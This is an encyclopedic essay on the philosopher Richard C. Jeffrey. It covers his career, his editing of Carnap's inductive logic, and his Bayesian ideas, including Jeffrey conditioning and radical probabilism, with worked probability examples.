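# Richard C. Jeffrey: his career, his work with Carnap and his place in Bayesian philosophy

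## Jeffrey's life and career, 1926–2002

Richard Carl Jeffrey (1926–2002) was an American philosopher and logician who spent the longest part of his career at Princeton University. He worked on Bayesianism, the view that rational belief comes in degrees and that these degrees should govern both learning and choice. People read him mainly for *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which gave the theory of rational choice a new form, and for his rule for revising beliefs when experience is suggestive but not conclusive, which philosophers now call Jeffrey conditioning. He also helped publish his teacher Rudolf Carnap's late work on inductive logic, the attempt to state rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

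In the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, James M. Joyce calls Jeffrey perhaps the leading philosophical advocate of Bayesian methods in decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of science. Fitelson (2005), reviewing Jeffrey's last book, *Subjective Probability*, counts him among the "all-time greats in formal epistemology", which uses mathematical tools to study knowledge and belief.

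### Degrees of belief and expected utility

A subjective probability, or credence, is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) introduces the idea with a ticket that pays $10 if there was once life on Mars and nothing if there was not. Someone who thinks $1 is the right price for the ticket, with no advantage to buyer or seller, has a probability of 0.1 for life on Mars. If the same person thinks one cent is the right price for a $10 ticket on *intelligent* life, their probability for intelligent life is 0.001.

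Prices of this kind have to be consistent with one another. Suppose the person who prices the first ticket at $1 would also sell, for $8, a ticket that pays $10 if Mars never had life. A buyer can take both for $9 and collect $10 whether or not Mars ever had life. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. Jeffrey treated the loss as a way of dramatizing an inconsistency. The two tickets together are equivalent to a $10 note, so the seller has valued the same thing at both $9 and $10. To avoid this inconsistency, the probabilities of a proposition and its denial must add up to 1. More generally, if a hypothesis can come true in several incompatible ways, its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those ways.

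Jeffrey left people free to form their own probabilities within such laws. Hájek (2004), in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, compares the laws of probability with deductive logic, which rules out inconsistent sets of sentences without settling which sentences are true. Jeffrey used an example adapted from a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's to show that statistics don't settle the rest either. The example defines a "goy" as a girl born before the 22nd century or a boy born after it begins. About 49% of recorded births have been girls. Every girl born so far is a goy and no boy is, so about 49% of recorded births have been goys too. If we take probabilities directly from these records, the first child of the 22nd century has a probability of 0.49 of being a girl and 0.49 of being a goy. But a goy born then would be a boy, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, not 0.98. Somebody therefore has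 to judge which statistics are relevant, even though everyone would make the same judgment.

Conditional probability is the probability of A supposing B, written P(A|B). Jeffrey explained it, too, with a ticket. This one pays $10 if there was intelligent life on Mars, pays nothing if there was only simple life, and returns its price if there was no life at all. Given the prices above, it should cost ten cents. To see why, put together two ordinary tickets: the one-cent ticket on intelligent life, and another that pays ten cents if Mars was always dead. The second is worth nine cents, since the probability of a dead Mars is 0.9. In every possible case the pair pays exactly what the conditional ticket pays, so the price should be the same. Ten cents for a chance at $10 corresponds to a probability of 0.01, which is also what the usual formula gives:

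P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero; here 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01.

Jeffrey denied that this formula defines conditional probability, although many textbooks present it as the definition. He pointed out, in effect, that a person can be confident that a coin will land heads with probability 1/2 if it is tossed, while having no opinion about how probable the toss is. In that case there is no probability of the toss to divide by.

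Under conditioning, the standard Bayesian rule for learning, a person who becomes certain of E replaces each probability P(A) with P(A|E). For example, if a probe brought back a fossil microbe that removed all doubt about life on Mars, the probability of life there would rise to 1 and the probability of intelligent life would rise from 0.001 to 0.01. Jeffrey's own rule is for cases where experience doesn't provide the certainty that conditioning requires.

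The last of the basic ideas concerns action. Give each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much the person values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

Exp(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S), where S runs over the possible states of the world.

Suppose a walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.3. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, and carrying it is worth 6 either way. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, against 6 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it at home. If the probability of rain is 0.5, the expected utility of leaving it drops to 5, and the walker should carry it. In this standard version, the probability of rain is the same whatever the walker does. Jeffrey's theory instead uses the probability of the state *given the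 act*.

### From Boston University to Princeton

Jeffrey, a Boston native, entered Boston University at sixteen. There he read Carnap's *Philosophy and Logical Syntax*, which made him "a teenage logical positivist", as he put it half a century later.

Logical positivism, or logical empiricism, took shape in Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and early 1930s. Its adherents held, roughly, that a claim has factual content only if experience could count for or against it. They treated logic and mathematics as a separate class, true by virtue of meaning alone, and dismissed most traditional metaphysics as having no content because it belonged to neither class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Empiricism* names Carnap as a leader of the Vienna Circle, the movement's central group, with the logician Kurt Gödel as a regular at its meetings and Carl Hempel among its wider associates.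 Jeffrey later worked with all three. Arden notes in *Guide to the Richard C. Jeffrey Papers, 1934-2002* that most of Jeffrey's teachers had taken part in the movement's European beginnings and that he learned his positivism from them.

Jeffrey was drafted after two years of college and served in the US Navy from 1944 to 1946. He went on to the University of Chicago, where Carnap had been a professor since 1936, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap (1891—1970)*. *Remembering Dick Jeffrey* (Stadler 2004) dates his studies under Carnap to 1946–51. He received his MA in 1952. He and Carnap worked on the foundations of probability and statistics and remained friends and collaborators until Carnap's death.

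Jeffrey then worked on the logical design of computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), first at its Digital Computer Laboratory and then at the Lincoln Laboratory. In 1955, the year he married Edie Kelman, he returned to philosophy as a doctoral student at Princeton. His supervisor was Hempel, by then a leading philosopher of science, known for his work on explanation and on how evidence confirms hypotheses. Jeffrey had his PhD by 1957, in what Hájek calls "a startling two years". He had also published his first paper, "Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses" (1956), the first of 85 items listed in his curriculum vitae.

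He then spent a year at Oxford on a Fulbright fellowship and returned to MIT for a year as an assistant professor of electrical engineering. He did not begin teaching philosophy until 1959, at Stanford, when he was 33. He stayed until 1963, then spent 1963–64 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton at Gödel's invitation and finished *The Logic of Decision* there. He next held appointments at the City College of New York (1964–67) and the University of Pennsylvania (1967–74), and taught at Princeton from 1974 until he retired in 1999.

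### Two logic textbooks

Many philosophy students first encountered Jeffrey through his logic textbook, *Formal Logic: Its Scope and Limits* (1967), which teaches the subject using the "tree method". Jeffrey writes in *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae* that the book was inspired by the logician Raymond Smullyan, who "cleared up" Evert Beth's tableau method for him one day on the street in New York. Beth, a Dutch logician, had tested arguments by sorting sentences into two columns, one for those supposed true and one for those supposed false. A tree needs only sentences supposed true, because it represents a false sentence by its denial.

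The method looks for a case in which the premises of an argument are true and its conclusion false. If every attempt to describe one runs into a contradiction, there is no such case and the argument is valid. Consider: if it rained, the street is wet; the street is not wet; therefore it did not rain. The tree starts with the premises and the denial of the conclusion:

1. If it rained, the street is wet.
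2. The street is not wet.
3. It rained.

Line 1 is true if either it did not rain or the street is wet, so the tree forks. The left branch adds "it did not rain", which contradicts line 3, and the right branch adds "the street is wet", which contradicts line 2. Both branches close, so the argument is valid.

A similar argument is invalid: if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; therefore it rained. The starting list consists of the same conditional, "the street is wet" and "it did not rain". The fork is the same as before, but this time neither branch contains a contradiction. An open branch describes a counterexample, in this case a dry day on which the street is wet, perhaps because a street-cleaning lorry has passed. A student can do all this with a pencil.

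For arguments whose validity depends only on "if", "or", "and" and "not", a tree always comes to an end. With "all" and "some", a tree may grow for ever, and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every such argument, whether it is valid. Jeffrey's second textbook, *Computability and Logic* (1974), written with the logician George Boolos, deals with limits of this kind. It covers what a step-by-step procedure can and cannot compute, and the major negative results of modern logic. The most important of these is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, and that a machine can list, leaves some arithmetical truth unprovable.

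Jeffrey credited Boolos with creating the logic half of the book, which he said had grown to two thirds by the third edition of 1989. Princeton University's *Emeritus professor Richard Jeffrey dies at age 76* describes the book as a bridge between general logic texts and treatises for mathematicians. In *Richard Jeffrey Dies*, the logician Greg Restall (2002) noted that Boolos and Jeffrey, who wrote his favourite text on Gödel's theorem and computability, were now both gone.

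Boolos had died in 1996. Jeffrey and John Burgess, a Princeton colleague, edited his collected papers, *Logic, Logic, and Logic* (1998). After Hempel died in 1997, Jeffrey edited his *Selected Philosophical Essays* (2000). "I miss them keenly," he wrote of the two men at the end of the short memoir that opens his curriculum vitae.

### Princeton years and recognition

Jeffrey was 48 when Princeton appointed him, nine years after he published his first book on decision. He brought out a second edition of the book in 1983 and collected his essays in *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992). He also wrote on topics well outside his two main subjects. "Preference Among Preferences" (1974) is about wanting to have different wants, as when a smoker wishes he did not crave cigarettes; Joyce calls it an early and influential account. In 1989 Jeffrey and Maria Carla Galavotti edited a double issue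 of the journal *Erkenntnis* on Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician whose view of probability Jeffrey had largely adopted, and he helped translate de Finetti's *Probabilismo* for it. He also wrote a 1994 paper with Robert Stalnaker on the meaning of "if" sentences, and another with Matthias Hild and Mathias Risse on how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him a member in 1994. He later served as president of the Philosophy of Science Association. Princeton University and Hájek both give his term as 1999 to 2000. The association's *PSA 1998 Program* (1998) lists him as delivering the presidential address in Kansas City on 23 October 1998, which at first seems to contradict those dates.

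Lists of the association's officers show that both dates are right, because Jeffrey gave the address before his term began. The December issue of the association's journal, *Philosophy of Science* (1998), lists Michael Friedman as president and Jeffrey as president-elect. The proceedings of the Kansas City meeting, Philosophy of Science's *PSA 1998* (1999), list Jeffrey as president. His successor, John Earman, instead gave his address as outgoing president in November 2002, according to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Bulletin 2003* (2003).

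Jeffrey called the address "I Was a Teenage Logical Positivist", later adding in brackets "Now a Septuagenarian Radical Probabilist". Radical probabilism was his name for the view he had reached, that knowledge needs no foundation of certainties. Hájek remembered the talk as full of history and extremely funny. He reports that Jeffrey said in it that he had had "two good ideas" in his life. These were the theory of *The Logic of Decision* and the rule for learning from uncertain evidence. Hájek thought the count far too low and would have added radical probabilism, which he considered related to the second idea but deeper.

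The next afternoon, the same meeting held a symposium in his honour, with Brian Skyrms in the chair and Jeffrey as commentator. Joyce argued that philosophers still needed the logic of decision, and Richard Bradley connected it with conditionals. The third speaker was Ethan Bolker, the mathematician whose theorems Jeffrey had used to build his theory. The programme gives part of Bolker's title as "What did Dick Jeffrey know and when did he know it?", but his paper was published in *Philosophy of Science* (2000) as "An Existence Theorem for the Logic of Decision".

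In his last years Jeffrey divided his time between Princeton and the University of California, Irvine, where he was a visiting distinguished professor. He died in Princeton on 9 November 2002, after a long illness. Stadler reports that Jeffrey had completed *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing* the day before. The book opens with a farewell letter to his "Comrades and Fellow Travelers in the Struggle for Bayesianism".

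Some of those comrades held a memorial symposium at the association's 2004 meeting. Hájek's contribution combines reminiscence with a long argument about Jeffrey's answer to a puzzle about infinite expected utility. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (online since 2022), also written in Jeffrey's memory, argues that his view can answer the objection that subjectivists are not entitled to call some probability judgments better than others.

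Joyce sees Jeffrey's direct influence in the work of the philosophers Abner Shimony, Skyrms, William Harper, Stalnaker, Bas van Fraassen, Hájek, Brad Armendt, Cristina Bicchieri, Joyce himself and Risse, Jeffrey's last doctoral student. Outside philosophy, he names the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, who worked out the mathematics of Jeffrey's learning rule in a 1982 paper, the mathematician Carl Wagner, and the physician Michael Hendrickson, who wrote an article with Jeffrey on probability in pathology.

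## Carnap's inductive logic and Jeffrey's work as its editor

Jeffrey's work with Carnap concerned inductive logic, which took up most of Carnap's time from 1942 until his death in 1970. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap distinguished two meanings of "probability". One is a long-run frequency, such as the rate of lung cancer in a population, which scientists find by observation. The other is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, which Carnap suggested thinking of as partial implication. He thought that, once we have settled on a language and its rules, we can calculate this degree of support without further observation, much as we can check that premises imply a conclusion without knowing whether they are true.

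### From one measure to a continuum

Hannes Leitgeb and André Carus explain Carnap's construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* using a small language with one predicate and names for four objects. If the objects are balls and the predicate is "red", there are sixteen complete descriptions of the balls, from all red to none red. Carnap required every description to have a probability above zero, so that nobody rules out a possibility before looking. He also required symmetry, meaning that descriptions with the same number of red balls get the same probability.

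Many measures meet these requirements. In an appendix to the book, Carnap picked out one, which he called c\*. It gives probability 1/5 to each possible number of red balls (0, 1, 2, 3 or 4) and divides that equally among the descriptions with that number. Only one description has all four balls red, so it gets the whole 1/5. Six descriptions have exactly two red balls, so each gets 1/30.

Suppose the first two balls are red. The descriptions in which they are red have a total probability of 1/3, and those in which the third is also red have a total of 1/4. The probability that the third ball is red is therefore 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4. It was 1/2 at the start, so c\* allows learning from experience. If all sixteen descriptions had the same probability, which may seem fairer, the probability of red would stay at 1/2 however many red balls came first.

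Carnap did not claim that c\* was the best possible measure. Two years later, in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), he set out an infinite family of them, which differ in the value of a single number, λ (lambda). Suppose there are k kinds of outcome, and n observations have included n_i of kind i. Then:

P(the next is of kind i) = (n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

Suppose someone draws 10 balls from an urn of red and blue balls (k = 2), returning each ball before the next draw, and 7 of them are red. With λ = 0, the probability that the next ball is red is 7/10, the observed proportion. With λ = 2, it is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 2/3. With a very large λ, it is close to 1/2, its value before the first draw.

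| λ | After 7 red in 10 draws | After 700 red in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.698 |
| 1,000 | 0.502 | 0.600 |

So the larger λ is, the more slowly a person moves from an initial even split toward the observed proportions. It works like λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds, which the real observations gradually outweigh. For the red and blue balls, c\* is the member of the family with λ = 2. The extremes are hard to defend, because someone with λ = 0 who has seen one red ball is already certain that the next will be red, and someone with an infinite λ never learns anything from observation.

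Between the extremes, neither logic nor the set of draws determines a value. Two people can see the same ten balls, reason without error, and arrive at probabilities of 0.667 and 0.6. This brought Carnap closer to the subjectivists, who expect reasonable people to differ in this way. In 1952 he was relaxed about the choice, comparing an inductive method to a saw or an automobile, which its owner replaces when he finds a better one. He later wanted more principled reasons for choosing a method than its past performance, but he kept enlarging the range of measures he counted as acceptable.

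### Exchangeability

Carnap's symmetry requirement is the condition that de Finetti had studied in 1931, now usually called exchangeability. A person's probabilities for a series of observations are exchangeable if they depend only on how many times each outcome occurs, not on the order. Red-red-blue is then as probable as red-blue-red.

De Finetti proved that exchangeable beliefs about a series that could go on for ever are the beliefs of someone who thinks that the balls come from an urn with a fixed but unknown proportion of red, and who spreads their confidence over the possible proportions. If the person considers all proportions p from 0 to 1 equally likely, the probability of red on the first draw is the average of p, which is 1/2, and the probability of red on both of the first two draws is the average of p², which is 1/3. The probability of a second red after a first is then 1/3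 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. Carnap's rule with λ = 2 also gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3. A subjectivist can therefore explain talk of "the unknown proportion" as a feature of someone's degrees of belief.

Carnap and de Finetti disagreed about the status of the condition. For de Finetti, exchangeability is a judgment that a person may or may not make about a particular series. It would be a poor judgment about the shots of an archer who improves with practice, since the last ten shots are better evidence about the next one than the first ten are. Carnap replied by distinguishing a person's credence at a given time from credibility, a function that represents how that person would respond to any body of evidence, starting from none. He held that credibility had to be symmetric, since with no evidence there is no reason to treat one individual differently from another. But he wrote that "a nonsymmetric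 credence function may still be rational", and that de Finetti, Savage and Jeffrey, who meant credence by "probability", were right to confine symmetry to special cases.

The λ rule has weaknesses that exchangeability does not fix. One is that it ignores resemblances between colours. Suppose the possible colours are red, orange and blue, λ = 3, and the first ball is orange. The probabilities of red and blue both fall from 1/3 to 1/4, although many people would expect an orange ball to count more in favour of red than of blue.

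The rule also handles general laws poorly. With λ = 2, after 1,000 red balls and no blue ones, the probability that the next ball is red is 1,001/1,002. The probability that the next million are *all* red is only about 0.001, and for an endless series it is zero, however many red balls have appeared. Carnap answered that we can measure our trust in a law by the probability that its next instance will conform to it. Critics thought that a scientist may reasonably give the law itself a probability above zero.

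### The two volumes of *Studies*

Carnap had intended to write a second volume of *Logical Foundations*. In 1960 he instead planned a series of articles, which *Studies in Inductive Logic and Probability* (1971) describes as "a surrogate for Volume II". Jeffrey was by then at Stanford, and Carnap had moved to Los Angeles in 1954.

Carnap and Jeffrey did much of their work together by post. Arden, who catalogued Jeffrey's papers for the University of Pittsburgh, describes letters to and from Carnap and his wife Ina, along with drafts and research notes that the two men exchanged. Many of the letters are carbon copies of ones Carnap wrote to other people, because he often included Jeffrey in those exchanges. This let Jeffrey follow the arguments behind the project as well as the drafts.

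Carnap died in September 1970, before *Studies in Inductive Logic and Probability, Volume I* (Carnap and Jeffrey, 1971) appeared. The volume contains an essay by Carnap on inductive logic and rational decisions, Part I of his "Basic System of Inductive Logic", and papers by younger writers. Jürgen Humburg wrote on the principle that seeing one thing of a kind should make the next more probable, and Haim Gaifman wrote on applications of de Finetti's theorem.

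Jeffrey wrote an introduction and a 57-page chapter, "Probability Measures and Integrals". Readers needed the chapter because Carnap had changed his mathematics. In 1950 he had attached probabilities to sentences of a formal language, but in the "Basic System" he attached them to sets of possibilities, as mathematicians do. A probability measure assigns sizes to such sets, with the whole set having size 1, and an integral averages over a continuous range, such as the urn proportions above. With these tools, philosophers working on inductive logic could use the theorems of statisticians and probability theorists directly.

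The second volume took another nine years. Jeffrey (1980), in *Studies in Inductive Logic and Probability, Volume II*, published Part II of the "Basic System", which runs to almost 150 pages, and included a section that had at first been held back, §21, on extensions that Carnap had not lived to finish. In Part II Carnap dealt with resemblance by placing colours and other qualities in a space with distances between them. One set of parameters reflects how much of the space each quality takes up, so the initial shares no longer have to be equal. If γ_i is the share of kind i, the rule becomes:

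P(the next is of kind i) = (n_i + λγ_i) / (n + λ)

Another set measures how alike two qualities are, and allows an orange ball to count for more with red than with blue.

Other people wrote the rest of the volume, and several worked on problems that Carnap had left open. Jaakko Hintikka and Ilkka Niiniluoto gave axioms under which a general law can have a probability above zero even in an infinite world. A translated paper by de Finetti dealt with partial exchangeability, which suits cases where order matters only in part. If someone tosses two different coins, for example, we may ignore the order of each coin's tosses but still need to know which coin produced which result. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman contributed related modern theorems.

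In "A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance", David Lewis agreed with Carnap that there are two concepts of probability, but thought Carnap had not chosen quite the right two. Lewis preferred credence, or degree of belief, and objective chance, a probability that belongs to the world whatever anyone believes. His "Principal Principle" connects them. Someone who is sure that a coin has a 0.3 chance of landing heads, and who has no information from after the toss, should believe to degree 0.3 that it will land heads. Jeffrey included the paper even though he denied that there are objective probabilities.

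### Where Jeffrey parted from Carnap

Jeffrey went on writing about Carnap for more than twenty years. His curriculum vitae lists "Carnap's Inductive Logic" (first published in *Synthese* in 1973), "After Carnap" (1991) and "Carnap's Voluntarism" (1994), among others. In "After Carnap" he described himself as a fellow-traveller who had collaborated with Carnap while heading for a destination closer to de Finetti's.

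Carnap and Jeffrey disagreed about where a person's probabilities come from. In Carnap's account, a rational person starts with an initial measure, fixed by reason before any evidence, and arrives at their present degrees of belief by conditioning it on everything they have observed. Jeffrey gave up this division between reason and experience, as Arden notes. He denied that there is any "ideal, unbiased starting point" for learning, in the words of *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*.

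The urn example shows why the division is hard to make in practice. A person whose probability for red is 2/3 may have seen 7 red balls in 10 with λ = 2, or 4 in 5 with λ = 4. We cannot tell which from the probability alone. Most people with an opinion about the weather or a diagnosis could not state their initial measure or list all their evidence, and Jeffrey did not think this made their opinions less respectable. He also doubted that experience always provides the certainties that Carnap's account needs.

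In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey accepted that science at its best has "identifiable canons of good thinking", but he did not expect to find them all in the definition of a function.

Jeffrey thought of himself as Carnap's follower in what he called "voluntarism", Carnap's belief that people have to choose their concepts and languages, since no fact makes one choice the true one. Jeffrey compared this to Descartes's view that the truths of arithmetic are true because God willed them, with Carnap putting human beings in God's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap* adopts the term and finds the attitude throughout Carnap's philosophy.

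Dewulf (2025), in *The Failed Reception of Voluntarism in Logical Empiricism*, argues that Carnap's first American students took over his technical methods but largely missed his voluntarism, the idea that reason leaves some choices open. Jeffrey came to stress this idea, which makes the freedom to choose λ look less like a defect in Carnap's system. In "After Carnap" he portrayed Carnap as someone who cared more about making progress on problems than about defending doctrines, and who abandoned several of his own. Jeffrey could therefore see himself as continuing in Carnap's spirit even when he dropped the initial measure.

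### How far Carnap moved, and who still defends him

The evidence suggests that Carnap became much more permissive about which initial measure to use but still thought that inductive logic should begin with one. This is a more limited change than a gradual conversion to subjectivism that Jeffrey then completed. Carnap went from one favoured measure to a continuum and then to a still wider family, and in his late work he wrote in terms of bets, decisions and rational belief. The historian of probability Sandy Zabell speaks of a "Carnap1" and a "Carnap2". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Carnap moved towards the Bayesians but that he apparently never gave up symmetry for initial measures. It also cites Marta Sznajder's argument that the change was largely one of terminology, and Carnap himself insisted that his basic view had stayed the same.

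Groves (2015) defends Carnap's approach in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, arguing that Carnap wanted formal tools for stating inductive assumptions precisely and left the choice among those assumptions to practical judgment. On this reading, some famous objections fail because Carnap never promised what they require. Imre Lakatos accused Carnap of abandoning the search for true axioms, but Groves replies that Carnap had never been looking for them. Nelson Goodman's puzzles about artificial predicates, like the "goy" example, show that logic alone cannot tell us which regularities to project. Groves answers that nobody else has managed to justify such assumptions either, and that Carnap's systems at least let us state them.

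Wesley Salmon raised a deeper objection, to the idea of partial implication itself. He asked how the colour of one ball could partly imply the colour of the next if separate events are logically independent. The measure that treats all sixteen descriptions alike respects that independence, but under it the colours already observed never change the probability of the next one. Jeffrey and John Kemeny, another of Carnap's collaborators, both replied to Salmon. Groves sides with Kemeny, who held that an inductive logic does not have to both respect independence and allow learning from experience. This seems right if inductive logic is a set of tools, though it leaves little of the original hope that support would be a weaker form of implication.

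In 1963 Hilary Putnam raised a different difficulty. He proved that for any computable method in a broad class, which includes c\*, there is a computable pattern that the method will never come to accept, even if every observation fits it. Carnap responded by taking up Putnam's suggestion that a method might take account of the hypotheses scientists actually propose. Leitgeb and Carus add that no inductive method succeeds everywhere, and they value Carnap's systems for making each method's assumptions explicit.

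French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, likewise compares Carnap to an engineer who looks for a design that is good enough for a purpose. He quotes Carnap's statement that inductive logic is meant "to improve our guesses", by rules that we may later replace with better ones. In a separate article, French presents Jeffrey's radical probabilism as part of Carnap's legacy.

If the choice of an inductive method is practical, the remaining disagreement with Jeffrey is also largely about whether it is worth writing down a general method before looking at the evidence, which is a practical question. A statistician who analyses thousands of similar samples has good reason to do so, because the method can then be checked and reused. Jeffrey had in mind cases like that of a doctor with one puzzling patient, who may have no such method to write down.

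## Learning without certainty: Jeffrey conditioning and radical probabilism

A doctor may also be unable to say exactly what she has observed. She may look at an X-ray and become more worried, yet be unable to write down a sentence that is certain and explains the change. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis thought there had to be such a sentence. "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain," he wrote in 1946, and he looked for the certainties in sense experience. Joyce reports that Jeffrey often quoted the remark in order to argue against it. Conditioning on E fits Lewis's view because it requires becoming certain of E first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* credits Jeffrey with showing how to do what Lewis thought impossible.

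### The polio vaccine

Jeffrey questioned certainty in the conclusions of science before he questioned it in the data. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey 1956), a paper that Hempel had suggested, took up an argument by C. West Churchman, R. B. Braithwaite and Richard Rudner that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgments. They held that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's examples came from quality control. A probability high enough to accept a batch of ball bearings for roller skates may be too low to accept a batch of polio vaccine.

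Jeffrey agreed that acceptance would require such judgments, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests give a probability of 0.99 that a lot of vaccine contains no live virus. A vet might reasonably inject a pet monkey with it while a physician refuses to inject a child. A scientist who had to either accept or reject the hypothesis could not serve both of them. The strictest standard of acceptance would be too strict for every less demanding use. A law of physics has so many uses that being wrong about it has no single set of consequences. The scientist should therefore report the 0.99 and let the vet and the physician weigh it against what they have at stake.

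People have to act, and action is often all or nothing. Jeffrey's example was a skater on Lake Carnegie in Princeton, who cannot fall only partway in. But the skater does not need to be certain that the ice will hold. If it is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, it makes sense to skate.

Jeffrey acknowledged that his proposal needed a theory of how evidence determines the probability of a hypothesis, and that it did not look much like science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations without assigning them a probability. Rudner had also objected that a scientist who reports a probability of p thereby accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest and allowed that the difficulties "may be fatal". To defend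 his answer to Rudner, he needed an account of how people can hold and revise probabilities without accepting anything.

Demski (2020), in *Radical Probabilism*, tentatively traces that account to Jeffrey's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to the Theory of Inductive Probability* (1957). In Jeffrey's later list of the places where he had argued for it, the earliest is chapter 11 of *The Logic of Decision*, followed by "Probable Knowledge" (1968).

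### The rule and its condition

Joyce illustrates the rule with a man who has ordered lager. Before drinking, he gives probability 0.95 to the drink being lager and 0.05 to its being ale. After a sip, he begins to suspect a mistake and changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.55, without becoming certain which drink it is.

How probable should he now think a headache tomorrow? Let us say that he gives a headache probability 0.1 if he drinks lager and 0.3 if he drinks ale. Then:

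- before the sip: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.11
- after the sip: 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.21

In general, let E₁, E₂ and so on be propositions of which exactly one is true. At any one time, the laws of probability require a person's probability for A to be the sum of P(E_i) × P(A|E_i). If an experience changes the probabilities of the E_i to new values q_i, and leaves every P(A|E_i) as it was, then:

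new P(A) = Σ q_i × P(A|E_i)

Conditioning is the special case in which one of the q_i is 1. If the drinker becomes certain that he has ale, the formula gives 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, which is P(headache|ale). The drawback of conditioning is that it cannot undo a certainty. Seeing the barman's tap marked "lager" could lower a probability of 0.55 for ale, but once ale has probability 1, conditioning on any later evidence that he thought possible will leave it at 1.

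The requirement that the P(A|E_i) stay fixed is called rigidity. Jeffrey pointed out that ordinary conditioning needs it too, and that a reader can verify both rules with a short calculation. The sip would violate rigidity if the beer also tasted unusually strong, since the drinker might then raise the probability of a headache *given ale* from 0.3 to 0.5. The drinker could fix this by using four possibilities (strong ale, weak ale, strong lager and weak lager) instead of two. With fine enough divisions, the formula fits almost any change of mind, but the drinker then has to supply all the new probabilities himself, which Jeffrey described as simply starting over from scratch.

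Some changes in belief alter a conditional probability but not the probability of its condition. Suppose the drinker reads that this brewery's ale rarely causes headaches. P(headache|ale) falls, while the probability that he is drinking ale stays the same. Richard Bradley, in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, treats such changes under a separate rule, Adams conditioning, and Demski reports that Bradley thinks none of the three rules covers every change. This is compatible with Jeffrey's view, since he never held that his rule was the only rational way to change one's mind.

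### Is there always something certain underneath?

Jeffrey used an example from Diaconis and Zabell to answer an objection that defenders of conditioning can raise, which is that the drinker did learn for certain that the beer tasted exactly as it did, and should condition on that. You are about to hear a record of either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud reading Shakespeare, and you think each is about equally likely. As soon as you hear the voice, you are 90% sure that it is Gielgud's. Definite features of the sound caused and justified the change, but you could not describe them in a sentence that you fully believe, and you wouldn't recognize the sentence if somebody else wrote it. People identify friends' faces and handwriting in the same way.

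Jeffrey found the point already in "Truth and Probability" by Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930. John Maynard Keynes had measured rational belief by its relation to what a person knows for certain. Ramsey objected that sometimes "I think I perceive or remember something but am not sure", and that this seems to be some ground for believing it.

David Lewis, Jeffrey's colleague at Princeton, insisted that an ideally rational agent could always express the content of an experience as one proposition and become certain of it. Hájek grants that this may be true of ideal agents, but thinks it need not be true of human beings. According to Schwarz, the standard picture assumes that an agent is certain to update on E if E is true and certain not to if E is false, but few people's eyesight is that reliable.

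The physicist E. T. Jaynes was harsher. He treated probability theory as the logic of an ideal reasoning robot, and dismissed Jeffrey's rule as an ad hoc modification of Bayes's theorem. The formula itself is not ad hoc, because it follows from the ordinary laws of probability plus rigidity. Several writers also proved that, on various measures of distance, the rule gives the probabilities closest to the old ones among all those that meet its conditions. One of these measures is closely related to the entropy that Jaynes championed. Jeffrey did not think the rule needed this support, and took the results as a sign that the measures were good ones. Jaynes has a better case if he means that his robot would never need the rule, since its evidence arrives as sentences. Jeffrey replied that "the senses are not telegraph lines" and that people are not built to receive evidence in this way.

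### Does the order matter?

The order of two updates can matter under Jeffrey's rule, though it makes no difference when someone conditions on two pieces of evidence. Demski gives an example with two correlated propositions, A and B, each starting at 50% probability. One experience sets B to 60%, and a second sets A to 60%.

| | Both true | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
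| B set to 60% | 36% | 16% | 24% | 24% |
| Then A set to 60% | 41.5% | 18.5% | 20% | 20% |

B ends at 61.5% and A at 60%. If the experiences come in the opposite order, A ends at 61.5% and B at 60%. Diaconis and Zabell proved that the order is irrelevant exactly when neither shift, if made first, would change the probabilities that the other one sets. Here the order matters because the first shift raises A from 50% to 52% before the second sets it to 60%.

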